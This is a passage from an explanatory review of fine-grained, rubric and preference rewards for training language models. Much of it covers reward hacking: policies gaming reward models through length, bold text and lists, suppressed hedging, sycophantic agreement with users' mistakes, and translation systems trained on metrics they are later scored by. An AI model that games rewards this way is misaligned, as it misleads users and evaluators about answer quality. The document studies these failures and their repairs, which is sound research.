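With one reward at the end, the training algorithm applies the same number to the whole answer, so every word becomes less likely, including those in the correct first sentence. The effect on correct words tends to cancel out because they also appear in good answers, but this takes many samples. With penalties on individual words, the simplest algorithm changes each word's probability according to its own reward, so only "higher" and "thiner" become less likely. More elaborate algorithms also count later rewards, since an early word can lead to a later mistake. They compare the rewards with a running forecast, and the rewards fall short of it mainly at the faulty word.

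Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the cleanest test of placement in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue sentences without toxic language, using an existing toxicity detector as the reward model. One version of the policy received a single reward at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence reduced the toxicity of the text so far, and negative if it raised it. Apart from a constant, the sentence rewards add up to the final reward, so the two versions differ only in when the reward arrives.

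The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. This score averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward at the end of the text, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. The text was also more fluent with sentence rewards. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long. The advantage of sentence rewards could be larger in long answers, where a single reward has to cover more words.

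### Do severity weights help?

In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to translation. Their labels came from xCOMET, a model that predicts error spans and their severity. They compared token-level rewards with sentence-level rewards, both calculated from xCOMET's predictions.

Token rewards did better on most automatic metrics that use neural networks. On a 2018 English–German test set, the score on one of these metrics, COMET22, was 87.18 before reinforcement learning, 87.10 after training with sentence rewards and 88.27 after training with token rewards. With a stronger translation model and newer texts, the three scores were 72.18, 72.41 and 74.66. But in French–English, xCOMET itself scored the token-trained system slightly lower (95.27 against 95.53), and in English–French the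 score on a character-matching metric fell from 67.60 to 60.07.

The choice of weights mattered more than the reported overall gain suggests. Ramos and colleagues tried five sets of weights in English–French, where the model scored 86.01 before reinforcement learning and 86.08 with sentence rewards.

| Weights | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
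| All errors equal | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Doubling penalties | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| MQM values reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| The researchers' own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |

Standard MQM weights gave no improvement. The whole gain depended on the researchers' own weights, in which a minor error lowers the reward by 4 points compared with correct text and a major one lowers it by 6. The ratio between the two penalties is 1.5, compared with the 5 that translation evaluators use. Ramos and colleagues attribute the gain to gradual steps between levels, since abrupt changes in reward can destabilise training. But the doubling penalties also rise gradually, and they didn't help. The researchers' weights are also all positive, so even a critical error adds a point and extra words raise the total. To keep translations from growing too long, the researchers rely on the training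 algorithm's limits on each update. With one language direction and one model, the experiment can't show which of these features made the difference.

Token rewards also make the penalty for an error depend on its length. Every token in a span gets the same severity weight, so a five-token major error carries five times the penalty of a one-token major error, whereas an MQM score penalizes them equally.

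Human evaluation favored token rewards less clearly than the automatic metrics did, and several of those metrics belong to the same family as the reward model. Two professional translators rated 200 translations from the 2018 test set. One scored token and sentence rewards almost equally on average (66.9 and 66.8), and the other scored sentence rewards higher (57.6 against 56.1). In a second evaluation, on newer texts of up to about 1,000 characters, token rewards led by 2.3 points out of 100, with the clearest gains on longer passages. This fits the explanation that a single reward becomes less informative as the text gets longer.

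### Separate rewards for separate faults

Besides placing rewards more precisely, developers can train a different reward model for each type of error. Wu and colleagues did this for answers to factual questions that came with reference passages. Crowdworkers marked irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable facts, and missing information. The total reward for a token is

reward of token t = Σ wₖ × Rₖ(segment ending at t) − drift penalty

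where Rₖ is the output of the reward model for error type k. The relevance and factuality models give +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to one with an error, at weights of 0.3 and 0.5. A relevant sentence with a false fact therefore earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and a relevant, correct one earns 0.8. The third model scores completeness once, at the end. None of the three takes severity into account, so a wrong date and a dangerous falsehood cost the same.

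For comparison, the same crowdworkers chose between pairs of answers. Marking errors in one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers to the same question. Wu and colleagues found that workers agreed more on each type of error than on preferences.

The preference-based reward model predicted only 57.2% of human choices, where guessing would get about half. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of its comparisons. Both models learned from pairs of answers using the same Bradley-Terry loss, but the completeness model treated the answer with less missing information as the winner. Its advantage therefore comes from the narrower question it was trained on.

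Human evaluators compared answers to 200 questions from policies trained with each reward. Answers from the policy with separate rewards were more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. They also contained fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text. Evaluators preferred them overall in 30.5% of cases and preferred the preference-trained policy's answers in 24.5%. That margin, 61 wins to 49, could easily be due to chance.

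The separate rewards also pulled against each other, as Wu and colleagues showed by removing one reward model at a time.

| Reward models used | Average length | Segments judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 52% | 83% | 0.27 |
| Without relevance | 179 | 25% | 77% | 0.74 |
| Without factuality | 78 | 72% | 64% | −0.18 |
| Without completeness | 94 | 57% | 80% | 0.12 |

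Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the reference passages, which made its answers very complete. Without the factuality reward, it answered briefly and often made things up. Small changes in the reward weights had similar effects. For example, raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a third and cut the share of sentences judged factual from 86% to 76%.

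Developers can use these weights to adjust a policy's behaviour, which a single preference score doesn't allow. But they have to decide how to weigh relevance against completeness, and they can't work that out from annotators' marks. The policies in this 2023 study were very small by current standards.

### From marks to rewrites

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (December 2025) found another use for marked spans in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Four annotators read pairs of long answers written from a source document by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They highlighted what they liked and disliked, selected reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per answer.

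Llama then rewrote each answer one disliked span at a time, with the annotator's reasons in its prompt. Each step produced a preference pair, with the revised version preferred over the previous one. CH-Wang and colleagues trained the policy on these pairs without a separate reward model. Nobody checked that every revision was an improvement, and the researchers acknowledge that some intermediate versions may be worse because they are inconsistent.

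All four annotators judged the same 100 items. Fleiss' kappa was 0.47 for the choice between answers, while agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this disagreement doesn't make the marks wrong, because nobody asked the annotators for a complete list and they might endorse each other's marks if shown them. That argument works for rewriting, which uses only marked text, but not for a reward model that treats unmarked text as correct, because every fault an annotator left unmarked would become a false label.

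Annotators took 455 seconds per pair when they marked spans and chose an answer, 9% longer than the 419 seconds they took when they only chose. In Song and colleagues' translation study, marking errors side by side took about three times as long as a plain choice. Here, reading the document and two long answers probably took most of the time, and annotators could stop marking whenever they liked.

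The researchers compared the resulting policies using Elo scores calculated from head-to-head judgments. A gap of 100 points means the stronger policy should win about 64% of the time.

| Training | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitating the fully rewritten answers | 1377 | 1353 |
| Human choices between two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original against version with one span fixed | 1525 | 1435 |
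| Original against full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each step against the next, same number of pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each step against the next, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The best method scored 169 points higher than ordinary choices, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time. This estimate comes from 263 human comparisons of answers to 40 prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. In the AI judge's larger set of comparisons, the best method also clearly beat ordinary choices.

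Most of the gain seems to come from the rewrites. Training on the original and the full rewrite accounts for 147 of the 169 points, although those pairs don't show the policy which span the annotator disliked. Presenting the changes one at a time adds 22 points, which could be chance. The stepwise method did almost as well with only 277 pairs, so the larger number of pairs doesn't explain the gain either. A rewrite differs from the original mainly in what the annotator disliked, whereas two independently written answers differ in many ways unrelated to the annotator's choice.

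The marks may still have mattered, because they identified what Llama should fix. To measure their value, the researchers would have needed a control in which Llama improved its answers without human marks, or with only an overall comment. They used no severity weights, so an awkward phrase and a false claim each produced one training pair. The study supports asking people what is wrong with an answer, but it did not test scoring errors by seriousness.

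### Checklists and rubrics against trained reward models

Rubric-based training became common in 2025, mostly with AI models writing and checking the criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares this approach with preference-trained reward models. A 72-billion-parameter language model read several responses to each instruction, listed the ways a response could fail, and weighted each item. The same model then scored new responses on every item, with help from small programs that checked things like word counts. In each pair, the response with the higher weighted average was labeled as preferred, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on these preferences.

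They repeated the training with four other sources of preferences. The table includes two of them: Skywork, a leading preference-trained reward model, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge giving one overall score without a checklist.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, whole prompt) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
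| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard (adjusted for style) | 42.8 | 50.3 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The last two columns are the best evidence in favour of itemising, because the judge was the same and the checklist won on all five tests, though the programs may account for some of the advantage. Against Skywork, the result was mixed, and each reward worked best on tests that resemble its own labels. Checklists did better on the first three tests, which count how many explicit requirements a response meets, and Skywork did better on the last two, where a judge decides which response is better overall.

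On RewardBench, Skywork was much more accurate than the checklist, with 98.1% against 88.5% on reasoning tasks and 93.0% against 71.4% on safety. Yet the policy trained with the checklist did better on three of the five tests. This weakens any conclusion drawn only from RewardBench scores, including that of NVIDIA's 2024 comparison.

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on medical questions. Stronger language models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt, and a small model used it to judge the policy's answers. In one experiment, they varied whether the judge had a rubric and whether a reference answer informed the judgment. These are the scores of the trained policies on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical test:

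| | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Overall rating guided by a rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

A rubric and a reference answer helped by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Rubrics written by people did about as well as synthetic ones (34.8). HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on them, but the rubric-trained policies also improved on multiple-choice science questions.

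Policies did better overall when the judge read the rubric's criteria and then chose one overall rating than when the reward was a weighted sum over the criteria. ESA annotators similarly mark errors and then set the score themselves. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, raise another objection to fixed weights. A response that meets one criterion worth 5 points gets the same reward as one that meets two others worth 3 and 2. The weights also don't reflect how well a criterion separates the responses being compared. A criterion that every response meets gives the policy nothing to learn from, however important it is. They replaced the weighted sum with a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates quality from the whole pattern of passes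 and failures. Their policy met more of the criteria, scoring 1.7 points higher across four sets of tasks than one trained with a standard method.

### Combining the labels

In the most direct recent comparison, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (May 2026), Weng, Hu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy several times on the same prompts and changed only the reward. One version used a newer Skywork reward model. The others used a general-purpose language model that gave an overall score, checked a rubric, or did both. The last version added programs that checked explicit constraints such as length.

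| Reward | Instruction following (IFEval) | Writing (WritingBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork, trained on preferences | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score from a judge | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Training with the rubric produced much better instruction following than training with the preference-trained Skywork model, but slightly worse writing. This isn't a fair comparison of label types, because the Skywork model had 8 billion parameters, while the judge had 35 billion and used rubrics written by GPT-5. Comparing the rubric scores with the overall scores is fairer because the same judge gave both. Itemising the score made no difference to instruction following but added 4.7 points on writing, which is surprising because writing quality seems harder to break into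 separate criteria.

When Weng and colleagues tested the same rewards on a newer version of RewardBench, the rewards ranked in a different order. The rubric reward scored 77.0, the overall reward 80.0 and the two combined 84.7. Weng and colleagues suggest that separate criteria catch specific requirements but miss how the parts of a response work together. As in the checklist study, the reward that ranked responses more accurately did not train the better policy.

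Developers are also combining the two kinds of label earlier in the process. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them, and rewards both when the judge picks the response annotators preferred. The resulting scores look itemised, but the rubrics aren't necessarily independent of the preferences they are supposed to improve on. If annotators favour long answers, for example, rubrics that reward length will help the judge match their choices.

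*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of label from the same people. Annotators read pairs of messages, such as emails, that AI agents had drafted for users. They marked whether each message leaked private information or left out something relevant, then chose the better one. Agreement (kappa) was 0.606 for the choice, 0.558 for leaks and 0.120 for omissions. The figure for omissions is low partly because annotators marked them in only 16.5% of messages. The researchers had also selected pairs in which most AI judges agreed on a winner, which probably made choosing easier.

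They then gave a language model all the annotations for a prompt, including the written explanations, and had it compare new responses to the same prompt. Rewards from this judge could train better policies than rewards from a reward model trained on the annotations beforehand. This is a promising way to use detailed feedback, but the judge was given the error labels, preferences and explanations together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped.

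## How do models game rewards learned from overall preferences?

Preference labels don't include annotators' reasons, so a reward model can predict choices from any feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, whether or not annotators cared about it. If the better answers in the training data also tend to be longer, the reward model can reduce its loss by scoring quality, length or a mixture of the two. The policy then raises its reward in whatever way takes the least change. Adding bullet points is easier than learning more medicine, so if the reward model slightly favours bullet points, the policy will probably add them before it gives better medical advice.

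### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step mathematically. If training maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result is

new probability of a response = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the response's reward, β is the strength of optimisation (higher when the drift penalty is weaker), and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

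Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Annotators prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, which gives it a Bradley-Terry advantage of only 0.2. The chatbot then agrees 40% of the time with β = 5, 65% with β = 10, and 93% with β = 20. If annotators had preferred the correction in 55% of comparisons, β = 10 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

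Optimisation generally makes a behaviour more common when the starting policy's responses that show it have a higher average e^(βr) than those that don't. At high β, a few responses with very high rewards can dominate this average. So even if a reward model scores corrections higher on average than agreeing answers, the policy can learn to agree too much if a few agreeing answers get very high scores.

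### When the reward rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this problem at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

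They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method moved the policy's probabilities from their starting point, using a quantity called KL divergence. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

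reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α describes the early gain and β how quickly it shrinks (this β is unrelated to the one above). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Beyond that point, the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

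Larger proxy reward models and more labels gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalizing drift from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

The labels in this experiment were perfect by design, because the gold model always chose the response it scored higher. Its scores were also the final measure of quality, so careless or biased annotation can't have caused the decline. Quality fell because the proxies scored unfamiliar responses wrongly. Gao and colleagues point out that any mismatch between human labels and what people want would add to the problem.

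Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy directly on preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, DPO and selection among finished responses.

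The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

best achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores, while a linear fit in M explained at most 57%. If K isn't the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ideal gain by only about 40%. Developers who buy more labels can let the policy drift further, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M. The study tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, not policy training, and its labels came from a model.

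### Longer answers

Chatbot Arena is a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) reports that in about 50,000 of these comparisons, the preferred answer averaged 192 words and the other 160. That gap alone doesn't prove a length bias.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of length and correctness on the choices of five reward models. Each school maths problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The oldest model did no better than chance with answers of normal length but usually picked the padded correct answer, so it was mostly rewarding length. Several newer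 models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

Trained policies also show this effect. Gao and colleagues mention that policies in other experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller policies, and those kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

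The labels are biased towards longer responses, but whether a reward model exaggerates or reverses this bias depends on how developers prepare the data and train the model.

### Heavier formatting

Formatting is the best-documented case because Zhang and colleagues followed it through all three stages. In the Arena votes, people favoured answers with bold text and lists. To test reward models, the researchers removed the formatting from 200 responses per feature and checked which version scored higher. One widely used Bradley-Terry model gave the bold version the higher score 95.5% of the time and the list version 68.5%.

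They then tested how many biased labels it takes to produce such a preference. They took about 72,000 pairs, removed every sample containing the feature, and added a small number of pairs in which the formatted response always won.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

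About 500 preference pairs were enough to make the reward model strongly favour bold text. It would take more ordinary labels to produce the same bias, because these pairs differed only in formatting.

Policies trained with these reward models used more bold text and lists than they had before training. The increase was larger in online training, where the policy keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score, as in reinforcement learning, than in offline training, where it learns from a fixed set. One round of online training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as offline training on 60,000.

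Some reward gaming reflects what people like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that in the training data of a popular family of reward models, annotators chose the response structured as a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was. Reward models' preferences also differed from people's less on lists than on any other feature in the study. The bias toward lists therefore comes mainly from the labels. The preference is reasonable, but it becomes a problem when a policy uses lists to answer questions that need a paragraph.

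### Confident tone

A confident tone earns reward partly because annotators overlook errors in assertive text and partly because they mark down expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that annotators in human preference data penalised phrases such as "I think" but did not favour phrases such as "I'm sure". A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and statements with added doubt −1.86. Models trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than doubt, while models without RLHF expressed doubt more often.

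The reward therefore mainly penalized hedging. Plain statements scored highest, so policies had little incentive to express certainty but a strong incentive to stop expressing doubt.

Newer reward models still favour confident answers. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the accuracy of the five models they tested fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one stated without doubt, which is more harmful. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) also found that every reward model it tested favoured responses that stated high confidence.

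### Flattery

The evidence on sycophancy differs between open praise and agreement with a user's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. But in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the version of an answer rewritten to add gushing praise and agreement only about half the time. Reward models chose it at a similar rate, while general-purpose language models used as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

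Shapira and colleagues measured agreement with mistakes using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges an earlier answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. A policy trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with mistakes more often than the model it started from.

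Reward models sometimes favour a user's wrong answer even when they can identify the right one. Fein and colleagues kept only questions for which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time.

Annotators may reward agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If they share the belief, having someone other than the prompt's author choose between the responses should help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

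### Biased labels, noisy labels and bad generalisation

These cases have three different causes. Annotators may consistently favour the wrong thing, they may choose inconsistently, or the reward model may learn the wrong pattern from good labels.

If the labels are biased, developers need different annotators or a different question, not more of the same labels. Asking for separate ratings of several qualities, rather than an overall verdict, seems to weaken some format biases without removing them all. GPT-4 labelled two of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues compared. In the one where it gave an overall verdict, the preferred responses were 36% longer than the others. In the one where it rated truthfulness, helpfulness and two other qualities separately and averaged the scores, they were 13% longer. The responses in the two datasets came from different models, so the rating method may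 not explain the whole gap. A reward model that scored several attributes was neutral about lists but preferred bold text 98% of the time.

Noise is less dangerous. Gao and colleagues show why with a simple model in which the proxy score is true quality plus independent random error. If both are normally distributed, then

expected gain in quality = gain in proxy score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

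where V is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Noise of this kind wastes optimisation, but quality keeps rising. Aouad and colleagues offer experimental support. They added enough noise to change 33.6% of the labels, and peak quality still grew with the amount of data in roughly the predicted way, although the fit was looser. More labels per pair, or a task on which annotators agree better, would reduce noise.

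A reward model can generalise badly even when every label is right, as in the gold-model experiment. Bad generalisation also seems to explain why the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured features, such as jargon and vagueness, that people disliked or were neutral about. Changing what annotators record can't fix this, because the model fails on responses that nobody has labelled. Labelling the policy's new responses and retraining the reward model should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, assuming α and β stay the same in every round.

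Developers can identify the cause by having people and the reward model judge pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. If most people favour the feature when they shouldn't, the labels are biased. If individuals change their minds when they judge the pair again, the labels are noisy. If people have no preference but the reward model scores the two responses differently, it has generalised badly.

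### How far do the repairs work?

Stopping early limits the damage from all three causes, but developers can't see the gold curve, so they need fresh human judgments to know when quality has peaked. A related fix is to select less greedily among finished responses. In one simulation in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, yet well-tuned, less greedy selection still earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onward.

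The obvious way to discourage long answers is to subtract points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* tried this while training a 3-billion-parameter policy.

| | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter but also more confident and less accurate. They probably became more confident partly because hedging adds words and reward models already score it low. Shorter answers may also have left less room for reasoning. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the repair worked. The paper surveyed 30 published repairs for various biases and found that none reported enough about the trained policy's other behavior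 to rule out similar side effects.

Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal representation of a response. They find the average difference between the representations of padded and concise answers, then remove that component before the model calculates a score. Across five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, while accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the penalty on hedging. It failed on flattery, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

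To reduce formatting bias, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for formatting and one for everything else, and kept only the second. This cut the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 54.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the model worse.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added training pairs in which the losing response had extra padding, jargon or another unwanted feature. Reward models then disagreed with people in 32.5% of cases overall, down from 39.4%, but disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had favored flattery less than people did before the change, so the extra pairs overcorrected them. The study didn't train policies with the resulting models.

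Another way to reduce flattery is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement, but applying it requires software that reliably detects the agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the software's mistakes. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the bias easier to find by calculating the reward from separate rubric scores, with weights fitted to preference labels. An AI model supplied the labels by following written principles that discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Penalising that weight made the trained policies less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

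There is weaker evidence for using the strength of each preference in the loss, through margins or scaling. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 comparison, only scaling improved accuracy, and that test used fixed pairs of responses. No published experiment seems to test whether either loss makes a reward harder to game. If annotators strongly prefer confident answers, using that strength in the loss could make the reward model more biased toward them.

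Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the lowest, so that a policy gains little from a response that only one model overrates. Aouad and colleagues cite studies led by Thomas Coste and Jacob Eisenstein as evidence that ensembles reduce overoptimisation. According to the title of Eisenstein's paper, they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. If they all learned from annotators who mark down hedging, they will give high scores to the same overconfident answer.

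## How do models game rewards built from error lists and rubrics?

People can't check every answer a policy writes during training, so developers use software to apply error lists and rubrics. Translation developers usually use a metric, which is a model that predicts human quality judgments, while rubrics are applied by a verifier. A policy can raise its score without writing better answers if the software makes mistakes or if the error list or rubric leaves out something that matters.

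### Translation systems that train on the metric

Before people judged the entries to WMT's 2025 competition, the organisers published an automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). For most languages, the ranking combined two scores from language models that judged translations in the style of ESA with three from trained metrics, including the error-span predictor xCOMET. The organisers warned that some competitors had used these same metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations, which could inflate their scores.

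One such entry was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a larger version of xCOMET and from a language model judge. It came first in the automatic ranking in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that when people judged 16 of the pairs, it tied for first place in only two, English–Italian and English–Korean.

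| Language pair | Automatic place | Place with human judges | Human score | Score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1 | 1 to 4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Estonian | 1 | 5 to 6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 8 to 12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |

The organisers say the training rewards may be the reason. That is plausible, but nobody submitted the same system without those rewards, so the size of the effect is unknown. The system still won the category for small open models in ten language pairs, and in several languages people ranked it just behind much larger competitors.

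Another entry, Laniqo, used quality metrics to choose among its candidate translations. In English–Czech it had the second-highest xCOMET score (0.608, against 0.574 for Gemini), but people gave it 66.1 out of 100 and Gemini 88.7. Laniqo started from a much smaller model, so it is surprising that xCOMET ranked it above Gemini. The two language model judges also scored it far below Gemini. Combining different kinds of scorer can therefore expose an inflated score, but this protection weakens when a developer trains on both kinds, as the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT did.

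The largest gap between automatic and human scores was in Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics but got 3.2 out of 100 from human annotators. GPT-4.1 had a lower xCOMET score (0.265 versus 0.388) but a human score of 77.0. Shy-hunyuan-MT probably scored so low with annotators because it wrote Standard Arabic, which they had to score 0. Some general-purpose models not tuned for the competition also got human scores below 4, so this failure can occur without training on metrics. But training on a metric that doesn't penalize Standard Arabic gives a system no incentive to learn the dialect.

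### Choosing the translation that a metric likes best

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, isolated the effect by keeping the translation model fixed. They generated 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English text and used a metric to select the one that scored best when compared with the others. They then scored the selected translations with several metrics, including COMET and BLEURT, which are trained on human judgments, and chrF and BLEU, which count characters or words shared with a reference translation.

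| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output, no choice | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Chosen by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Each trained metric rose when it was used to choose the output and fell slightly when the other one was used. The drop in chrF and BLEU is weaker evidence of a problem, because a good paraphrase also shares fewer words with the reference. However, Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human scores from WMT's 2024 competition and found that it similarly overrated a system that had used COMET to choose its output.

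The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric from the one used in development. This works poorly if the two metrics share biases, and most trained metrics have similar designs and learn from similar data. At the level of individual translations, using BLEURT to choose outputs also distorted COMET scores, though less than using COMET did.

COMET learned from overall ratings, so this experiment is better evidence about trained metrics in general than about error lists. A smaller test in the same paper used InstructScore, a language model that lists a translation's errors and adds up penalties for them. Using InstructScore to choose the Chinese–English translations lowered the average penalty from 6.07 to 4.86 points. COMET scores also fell, from 81.58 to 81.00, and chrF scores fell from 49.80 to 47.24, although another language model judge gave the new translations slightly higher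 marks. InstructScore therefore probably missed more errors in the new translations, which would explain part of the apparent drop in errors.

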